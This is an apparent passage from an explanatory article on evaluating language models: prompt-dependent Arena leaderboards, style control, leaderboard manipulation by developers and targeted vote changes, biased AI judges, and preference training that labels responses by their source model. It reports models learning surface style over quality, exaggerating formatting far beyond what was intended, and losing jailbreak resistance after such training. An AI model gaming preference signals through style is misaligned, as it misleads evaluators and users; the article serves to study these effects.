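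Now suppose that 40% of the prompts are arithmetic, 35% are poems and 25% are translations. A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The average win rates are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, so a leaderboard that weights all pairs equally puts B first. But A is best at arithmetic, the most common kind of prompt, and usually beats B, so a company choosing between those two should buy A. Removing C from the leaderboard would put A ahead of B, even with no new votes.

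### A leaderboard for each prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, let each model's score depend on the prompt. They take a small language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a score for each of 130 source models. They then train it on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes. For prompt z, the chance that model i beats model j is the logistic function of

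θᵢ(z) − θⱼ(z).

The network computes the models' scores θ from the prompt alone, so it can rank the models for a new prompt before any of them has answered it. If the scores were the same for every prompt, they would give the ordinary leaderboard.

Collecting separate votes for each kind of task would take much longer. Queries about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL leaderboard needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total.

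A company with many prompts may still want one ranking for all of them. The method calculates each model's chance of beating every other model on each prompt, then averages these chances across the prompts. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores generally can't reproduce the averages exactly, so the method finds the scores that fit them best. If the prompt-level scores were exact, the result would match a leaderboard fitted to unlimited votes on the company's prompts.

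Frick and colleagues also consider a simpler alternative, averaging the scores θ(z). With 18% arithmetic, refitting puts B ahead by 7 points, while averaging puts A ahead by 11. Refitting therefore preserves the usual meaning of a leaderboard score as a summary of win rates. But it can't remove a circle, and for an even mix of arithmetic, poems and translations it would again give A, B and C equal scores.

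The prompt carries a lot of information about which model will win. On 41,507 held-out votes, the best prompt-dependent version's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard's predictions was several times the ordinary leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. For example, the network predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much worse on a suspenseful horror story. With only 100 to 250 prompts about mathematics or in Chinese, refitting came close to the leaderboard fitted to actual votes in that category.

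Instead of choosing one model, users can also send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score for it. If 18% of prompts were arithmetic, a router that sent arithmetic to A and poems to B would beat B 57% of the time, counting poem contests as even because B would write both poems. Frick and colleagues entered four such routers in Chatbot Arena in January 2025, each choosing among 34 models. The best router scored 1,389 points and the strongest single model it could choose scored 1,364, a 25-point lead that corresponds to a 54% win rate. The lead was 51 points when each competitor was scored on its own weakest category.

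The 25-point lead probably exaggerates the benefit a little. The four routers shared 8,616 votes, so each score had an interval of about ±15 points if the votes were evenly divided. If the routers were equally good, the highest score would then be about 8 points too high on average. The second-smallest network size also produced the best router, which Frick and colleagues attribute to chance. But all four routers beat the strongest single model.

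One version of the method also uses "both are bad" votes, because ordinary votes show which models are better on a prompt but not whether any of them is good. Frick and colleagues add an imaginary bad model with a score of zero and set

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)),

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two models' scores for the prompt. If both scores are 0, a third of voters reject both answers. If both are 2, only 6% do. The scores for different prompts then have a common zero point, provided voters are equally demanding about every kind of prompt.

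### Holding style fixed

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. *Style control* tries to remove this influence by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues, who followed Arena's method in their contest between AI agents, write the chance that A beats B as the logistic function of

ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z terms measure differences in the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), list items, headers and pieces of bold text. For a count f, the difference is (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over all comparisons. A 300-token answer compared with a 100-token answer gives 0.5 before rescaling. The regression estimates both the γ coefficients and the models' scores from the votes.

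Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025. The coefficients it published in 2024 differ from those in Huang and colleagues' two rounds of voting in October 2026:

| Difference between answers | Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
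| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

With Arena's length coefficient of 0.249, an answer that is one standard deviation longer but otherwise equal wins 56% of the time, which is worth 43 points. The 2026 estimates are imprecise. In the first round, the 95% interval for length runs from −0.04 to 0.37, so the apparent increase in the second round could be chance.

Style control can still change the ranking. Without it, NVIDIA's own chatbot, the fixed reference, scored 1,182 points in the first round, and the best of the agents' chatbots, trained by GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. With style control, NVIDIA's chatbot scored 1,094 and GPT-6 Astra's scored 1,095. The spread between the best and worst of the ten agents' chatbots fell from 365 points to 208.

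The controlled score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. Users may never see such a pair of answers. In the second round, style control again gave the Astra-trained chatbot and NVIDIA's similar scores, 1,061 and 1,054. But when Huang and colleagues collected extra votes on the leading models, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 direct contests with the Astra-trained one and lost 18. Some of those contests used web search, which the scores exclude, but the result illustrates how two models with similar controlled scores can differ greatly in how often people prefer their actual answers.

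The estimate also depends on variation in style within each pair of models. If A's answers were always one standard deviation longer than B's, votes between the two would determine only the sum of A's lead and the length coefficient. Votes on other models could determine the coefficient, but only if length affected those votes equally.

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) studied 30,000 votes on 17 models that answer questions about images, and found that the effect of answer length on votes varied with the kind of prompt. The length coefficient was 0.46 for requests to describe an image, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.19 for homework. A single coefficient for all prompts would therefore correct too little for length in image descriptions and too much in homework. Voters rejected both answers in 11% of comparisons between image descriptions, against 31% for homework. Chou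 and colleagues suggest that when both descriptions are reasonable, voters may decide by style.

InternVL2 was the highest-ranked open model in that study, placing ninth overall and seventh for image descriptions. Its rank fell in most categories after Chou and colleagues controlled for style, and they attribute its high position largely to style rather than ability. Reka Flash and Llava 1.6 also fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose. InternVL2 and Reka Flash wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. Chou and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained these two models to write answers that attract votes, which the paper describes as "not necessarily bad".

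The main objection to style control, as that remark suggests, is that style is part of what users want. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain an explanation that a short one leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' contest, the median answer length of the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the two rounds, and the chatbot's style-controlled score went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Some of this gain may have come from other training, but 61 tokens leave little room for a useful explanation. Length and content are hard to separate. In the first round, median length had a correlation of 0.78 with the uncontrolled scores and still had one of 0.72 with the controlled scores.

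Chou and colleagues also added the number of named entities, such as people and places, in each answer. Voters liked specific answers, especially when they had asked the model to identify something in an image. But when a user asks what a building is, its name is the answer, so holding specificity fixed would deny a model credit for doing what the user asked.

A company that plans to specify the length and format of its chatbot's answers has a reason to prefer the controlled score, while one that will use the model's default length and format should look at the uncontrolled score.

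### Which models and votes enter the fit

A developer can also raise a published score by choosing which versions to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in early 2025, before it released Llama 4. To measure the possible advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B on Arena. Some of the researchers had competed there with their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had an interval of about ±20 points, so chance alone would typically put identical copies about 12 points apart.

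Two different versions of a larger model, also entered for the study, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If those versions really differ, publishing the better one is partly ordinary product development, because users get the version that voters prefer. Only the part of the lead that comes from lucky votes is an error. The size of the total advantage is unclear from the study's simulations, since one passage gives about 100 points for testing ten variants and another gives about 50 for testing twenty.

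Arena's rule of waiting for votes cast after the release addresses the part of the variant's score that came from luck, because the developer chose the variant before those votes existed. It doesn't address the advantage of testing many genuinely different variants on Arena's users.

A developer can also train on Arena's prompts. The researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data, then tested them on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training set. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain on Arena prompts didn't extend to general knowledge.

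Changes in the prompt mix can make old scores misleading, even if no developer tries to influence the scores. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But 205 of the 243 public models in the study had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, so their scores mostly reflected earlier prompts.

Suppose models A and B are compared while half the prompts are arithmetic, and A is then withdrawn with a score 108 points above B's. The share of arithmetic prompts later falls to 10%, and a new model, C, beats B 60% of the time.

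| Model | Leaderboard score relative to B | Score relative to B with the new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | +108 | −35 |
| C | +70 | +70 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

A stays first on the leaderboard although it would now lose to B 55% of the time. C has never been compared with A, so its position below A depends entirely on the assumption that the old and new contests measured the same thing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates four models and two kinds of task, and finds that retiring one model during such a shift produces a completely different ranking.

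A few votes can change which model ranks first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) presents a method for finding the most influential votes. It calculates how the fitted scores would change if a vote had slightly more or less weight, then removes, reverses or adds the votes that would most change a chosen result. In an Arena dataset with 57,477 votes on 64 models, removing 5 votes or reversing 3 was enough to change the top model, while 30 random changes barely affected the ranking.

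The top two models must have had almost equal scores for this to happen. Models in that dataset had about 1,800 votes each on average. With that many votes, reversing one vote between two models changes the gap between their scores by less than a point, while each score has a confidence interval of about ±16 points. The test therefore shows that the data couldn't establish which model was first, which the confidence intervals would also show. It doesn't show that a few votes can make a weak model rank as a strong one.

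Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked of two neighboring models to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena dataset, reversing one vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter test took 12, which is still a small number for an attacker who can choose which votes to change.

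Removing a whole model had a wider effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes from the Arena data, 28 other models changed rank, by up to 10 places. Most of these changes were between models with similar scores, since the order changed for only about 1.5% of all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, removing an opponent would change the other models' scores only because there would be less data. With the circular win rates above, removing C reverses the order of A and B however many votes there are.

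### Scoring the questions too

A leaderboard normally gives scores only to models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, also give each question a difficulty b and a *sharpness* a, which measures how well the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with ability θ succeeds on the question with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Educational testing has long used this formula for pupils and exam questions. Li and colleagues apply it to benchmark questions with known answers and to open-ended Arena prompts, where a reward model scores the responses. The chance that people prefer model i's response to model j's on an Arena prompt is then the logistic function of a fitted constant times (pᵢ − pⱼ). If the reward model scores both responses very low, the fit counts both as failures and neither as the winner.

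The result is one ability score that has to explain both correct answers and preferences. Li and colleagues tested the method on 18 models and compared its rankings with those from benchmarks alone and preferences alone. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Subject | Benchmark ranking and preference ranking | DualEval and benchmark ranking | DualEval and preference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
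| Coding | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Other knowledge | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In mathematics, the reward model often did not prefer responses from the models with the most correct answers. DualEval's ranking for mathematics is almost the same as the benchmark ranking, while its ranking for other knowledge is closer to the preference ranking. The joint score is a compromise between benchmark and preference results, and the data in each subject determine which has more influence.

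Combining the sources makes the ranking less sensitive to the choice of reward model. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a public reward model in place of Arena's own. In the three subjects with benchmark questions, the two versions of DualEval's ranking correlated at between 0.84 and 0.99. For everyday requests, which had no benchmark questions, the correlation was only 0.25. But both versions used the same benchmark results, so some of this stability would remain even if the preference data were useless. With the public reward model, DualEval correctly predicted about 60% of clear preferences on held-out questions, compared with 68% to 78% with Arena's.

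The difficulty scores help an evaluator choose questions. In the three subjects with benchmarks, the most informative 10% of questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. But difficulty scores don't let models have different strengths within a subject. Sharpness is always positive, so the model with the higher θ has the higher predicted chance of success on every question. If arithmetic and poetry were in the same subject, DualEval couldn't represent model A being better at arithmetic and model B being better at poetry. Li and colleagues fit each subject separately, so a model's strength can still vary between subjects.

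### When a better judge gives a worse ranking

Evaluators often use AI judges in place of voters, and choose a judge by how often it picks the better of two responses. That doesn't show how well the judge will rank models. Suppose people prefer A's response in 55% of comparisons. One judge gets 30% of the comparisons wrong at random. It gives A 52% of the wins, since

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52,

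and so ranks A first if there are enough comparisons. Another judge gets only 10% wrong, but every mistake favors B. It gives A 45% and ranks B first.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges: ten language models, each used in four ways, and eight reward models. Each judge scored responses from 63 models to the same 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting model rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Judges that scored better on RewardBench, which tests choices between pairs of responses, didn't always rank the models better. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked the models about as well as much larger language models did.

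As in Landesberg's best-of-four test, rating responses separately generally worked better than comparing them directly. The direct comparisons in this test were with a fixed model's responses. Every model in this test answered the same prompts, so prompt offsets cancel.

Many judges shared biases for or against particular models. Most favored Athene-70B so strongly that they often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. More prompts wouldn't correct such a bias, and more judges wouldn't help much if they shared it. However, some of the disagreement between judges and humans could come from differences in the prompts, because the Arena votes used a different set, which Gera and colleagues assume was similar.

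A judge can exaggerate the gap between two models and still rank them correctly. When people preferred one model to another about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama 405B often did so more than 90% of the time. Judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings (a correlation of 0.55), while judges with stronger biases towards particular models tended to produce worse ones (−0.56). Exaggerated gaps are therefore acceptable to a developer who wants only the order of the models, but not to one deciding whether a better model is worth its price.

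*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter when there are few models. Five judges evaluated the same 4,000 contests between nine models. Two reversed only 2 of the 36 pairs in the human ranking, two others reversed 6, and the fifth reversed 15. A majority vote of all five reversed 4, more than the best single judges. Two inexpensive judges agreed with people more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic.

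With only nine models, however, the rankings alone couldn't show whether a judge was biased. For each of the five judges, random mistakes at the same overall rate could have produced a ranking that agreed with the human one to the same degree. To find a bias, an evaluator has to check whether the judge's mistakes favor particular source models, which requires keeping the models' names in the data even when the judge never sees them.

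## What is learned when the source model decides the label

A developer can build preference data without having anyone judge the responses, by sending each prompt to two models and always marking the stronger model's response as preferred. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with two models from the same family, treating the larger one as stronger. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, but training applies it to the response itself.

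Letting the source model decide the label can mislabel many responses. In the two-model example, with equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and poems, A counts as the stronger model, but a developer who always prefers A's answers will disagree with 60% of voters on poems.

### The reward is a guess about who wrote the answer

Suppose the stronger model writes response y to prompt x with probability p₊(y|x), the weaker model writes it with probability p₋(y|x), and the two write independently. Now take all the records for this prompt that contain two particular responses, y and y′. The label favors y if the stronger model wrote y and the weaker one wrote y′, which has probability p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x). It favors y′ if they wrote them the other way round, which has probability p₊(y′|x) p₋(y|x). The share of these records that favor y is therefore

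p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x) / [p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x) + p₊(y′|x) p₋(y|x)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p₊(y|x) p₋(y′|x) turns this into

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))), where r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the log ratio of the two probabilities as the reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove this result and note that developers can guarantee the independence it requires by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. The data then fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even though the formula has no term for quality. The reward measures how strongly the text suggests that the stronger model wrote it.

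Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that any preferences fitting the Bradley-Terry model could have come from two independent generators. The win rates alone therefore can't show whether anyone judged the answers.

### Lists and correct answers

Suppose the strong model uses a list in 80% of its answers and the weak model in 20%. The strong model is right 70% of the time and the weak model 50%, and neither model's use of lists depends on whether the answer is right.

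| Answer | Share of strong model's answers | Share of weak model's answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a list | 56% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Wrong, with a list | 24% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Right, without a list | 14% | 40% | −1.05 |
| Wrong, without a list | 6% | 40% | −1.90 |

A list adds 2.77 to the reward and being correct adds only 0.85, so a wrong answer with a list gets a higher reward than a correct answer without one. In pairs of such answers in the data, the label favors the wrong one 87% of the time.

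Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for how well one feature predicts the label. Someone who always guesses that the answer with the feature is preferred, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it, is right with probability

½ + ½ × (the difference between the two models' rates).

That is 80% for lists and 60% for correctness. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the difference in rates stays the same.

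A small overall difference can also be misleading. Suppose the strong model uses lists in 80% of its responses to arithmetic prompts and 20% of its poems, while the weak model uses them in 20% and 80%. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use lists half the time, so lists don't predict the label overall. But a network that reads the prompt can use them to predict 80% of the labels correctly.

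Most prompts have only one pair of responses, so a network has to rely on features that recur across prompts. Lists are much easier to detect than arithmetic mistakes, so a real reward model could favor lists even more than the table suggests.

### How a student can overtake both teachers

The same formula explains why this kind of data can work surprisingly well. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal policy for the log-ratio reward is proportional to

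π_ref(y|x) × [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]^(1/β).

Suppose β = 1 and the model in training, the student, is right 80% of the time, better than either source. Its odds of being right are 4 to 1. The strong model's odds are 7 to 3 and the weak model's are even, so training multiplies the student's odds by their ratio, 7/3, and the student ends up right 90% of the time. If it had learned to imitate the strong model, its accuracy would have fallen toward 70%. However, if the student used lists in half its answers before training, it uses them in 94% afterward.

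Geng and colleagues' *delta learning hypothesis* is that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even if both are too weak to be worth imitating. They tested it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained on example answers. Before preference training, the model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average scores of the two sources | Student's average after training |
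|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 and 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 and 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 and 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | Many models, some much stronger | 63.0 |

The best source-labeled data did as well as the Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o's judgments alone cost about $10,000. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels instead lowered the average to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small, but they suggest it matters which answer is labeled as better.

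Another of their experiments shows what happens when the difference is purely one of style. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. The researchers then trained copies of it on answers with two or three such sections:

| Training | Sections per answer afterward |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer three sections to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two sections to three | 1.1 |
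| Prefer one answer with three sections to another with three | 6.1 |

The model that learned to prefer responses with three sections over responses with two went far beyond three and made nearly every word a heading. Training exaggerates whatever difference separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones, whether or not that difference is useful.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a list of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its weights and the true ones. Training moves the student in the direction of the strong teacher's weights minus the weak teacher's. Let α₊, α₋ and α₀ be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the strong teacher, the weak teacher and the student. The student improves, if training stops soon enough, when

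(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. With thousands of weights and randomly chosen teachers, the overlap is usually close to zero. For example, if the student is 80% accurate, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and there are more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

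The proof assumes that the errors are unrelated, but language models often learn from similar data and share habits, such as writing too much. If the strong teacher has more of a habit that the student already overdoes, the overlap is positive and training can make the student worse.

### The same method in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the largest use of this method among the studies here. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models, some of which write out their reasoning before answering. Few other open models show their reasoning, so the developers couldn't use the usual wide pool of models. They collected 200,000 pairs of responses, one from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, and labeled the response from Qwen3 32B as preferred.

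An early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while preference training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. However, preference training lowered the score on a test of following explicit instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

The two sources were very far apart, averaging 83.2 and 35.1. If these were the percentages of right answers in the earlier example, being right would add 2.2 to the reward instead of 0.85, close to the 2.77 that a list adds. Style is therefore less able to dominate the reward when the sources differ widely in quality.

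The developers also removed preferred responses that mentioned other AI companies, but left the rejected responses unfiltered. Such a mention then suggests that the weaker model wrote the response, so the reward discourages it. Here the developers want the model to learn this, because Olmo shouldn't introduce itself as Qwen. For their models that answer without showing their reasoning, they combined source-labeled pairs with pairs labeled by an AI judge, and found that the two complemented each other.

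### Less success with other pairs

Curci and colleagues found much weaker results. They took the prompts from a dataset made for OLMo 2, an earlier model family, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. They replaced those responses with new ones from a single pair of models and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. Training on the AI-judged data raised the average benchmark score of each of the six models in their main test. Training on responses from the pair Qwen3 4B and 0.6B raised it for three models and lowered it for the other three.

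They also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was designed for. The judged data raised its average by 4.80 points, while five source-labeled datasets changed it by −0.88 to +0.67 points. One of the five used the same two Qwen3 models as Olmo 3, but without written reasoning.

During training, the policies matched the labels on source-labeled data about 27% more often than on the judged data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. This would be expected if they had learned to recognize the source. In the Qwen3 pairs, the preferred response was longer about 82% of the time. In the OLMo 2 pairs, length predicted the source poorly, but 11 style features, such as bold text and the symbols used for mathematics, still identified it. For answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier that used only these features scored a random preferred response above a random rejected one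 83% of the time. For another pair of models, which the researchers chose as an extreme example, it did so 100% of the time.

To test whether the pair itself was the problem, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and labeled the higher-tier model's response as preferred. A middle-tier model could therefore write either the preferred or the rejected response.

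| Student | Average change, single pairs | Change, nine models | Change, judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more source models helped three of the four students, but closed less than half the gap to training on judged data. Variety removes a stylistic clue to the label only if several pairs of models answer each kind of prompt. If one pair answers all the arithmetic prompts and another writes all the poems, the student can still learn each pair's habits separately.

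It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues matched the results of training on judged data and Curci and colleagues couldn't. The student's model family doesn't explain the difference, because Geng and colleagues also matched judged data with OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8). Length may be part of the answer. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred responses were shorter, averaging 709 tokens against 777, perhaps because the weaker model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition is useful. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, and in their Qwen3 data the preferred responses were usually longer. But their OLMo 2 pairs also gave poor results, without a clear difference in length. Training the same student on both groups' pairs would show how much the results depend on the choice of source models.

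### Safety training

A stronger model can also be worse at what a developer wants to teach. Geng and colleagues trained a student model to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The student refused openly harmful requests as often as before, but its average score for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suggest that the labels favored the wrong model, since the 3B model scored only 57.6 on these tests and the 1.5B model scored 71.1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the larger model in the Llama pair resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and the student's score still fell to 82.0. Training on the judged Tülu 3 data lowered the score to 79.1. All these datasets used the same prompts, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

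In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety training by building several preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and using each to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o identify the fully harmful responses. The table gives the share of fully harmful responses for three of the models.

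| Preferred and rejected responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's over the student's | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger open model's over the student's | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, by reward model | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best and worst of the student's own, by reward model | 16% | 3% | 29% |

Source labels gave by far the worst results. The third row also mixes sources but has a reward model judge the responses, and it produced safer models, so much of the harm came from the labels rather than the mixing. Using only the student's own responses made the models safer still. Both responses in such a pair come from the same model, so the student can't learn to tell them apart by source.

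Models trained on general prompts with the same methods scored almost equally well on five general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem. The comparison doesn't include the models before preference training, so it doesn't show whether source labels made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

In these source-labeled datasets, the student is also the rejected source. With β = 1, p₋ and π_ref therefore cancel in the formula for the optimal policy, which leaves p₊. The optimal policy would be an exact copy of GPT-4o, which would presumably refuse most harmful requests. But Wang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio p₊/p₋ to the tenth power and greatly exaggerates any difference between GPT-4o and the student. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the student had learned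 an easy way to tell the responses apart. A simple linear classifier could also separate them almost perfectly.

Another drawback of source labels is that they mark the student's refusal of a harmful request as rejected, however good the refusal is.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the clues from a similar dataset, in which the preferred responses were human-approved ones from an existing dataset and the rejected responses were the student's. The share of harmful responses was 51% originally, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, differences this small could be due to chance. The log ratio adds up every clue to the source, so the other clues remain when one is removed.

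### When source labels are safe to use

In the example with lists, source labels rank the answers correctly if the two models use lists at similar rates. If the strong model used lists in 60% of its answers and the weak model in 40%, a right answer without a list would score −0.07 and a wrong one with a list −0.11, so the right answer would rank only slightly higher. If both models used lists equally often, only correctness would affect the reward.

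A developer can check this before training by fitting a classifier to style features alone, as Curci and colleagues did. A classifier trained on the full text is harder to interpret, because it might identify the stronger model by its better answers. The developer should also compare the sources on each kind of prompt and on safety, because the model with the higher overall score may be the wrong one to prefer. In the two-model example, the developer would prefer A's arithmetic and B's poems.

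Labels based on the source model don't have to match response quality on every pair. GPT-4o's labels matched Geng and colleagues' size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs in their best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead changed the student's average score only from 63.4 to 62.9. Labels based on judgments of the responses are not necessarily more consistent. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five public preference datasets with a separate reward model, whose preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them.

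The disagreements are still worth finding. In the example with lists, the weak model is right and the strong model wrong in 15% of pairs. If a developer discards these pairs, a right answer never loses to a wrong one in the remaining data. The best fit then puts correctness above everything else, and lists matter only when both answers are right or both are wrong. The developer could instead keep only pairs in which both answers use a list or neither does, but that would discard 68% of the data and leave in any other clues to the source model that nobody thought to check.

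Discarding wrong labels is easy for arithmetic because a program can check the answers. For poems, someone has to read both responses and decide which is better, which is the work that source labels were meant to avoid.
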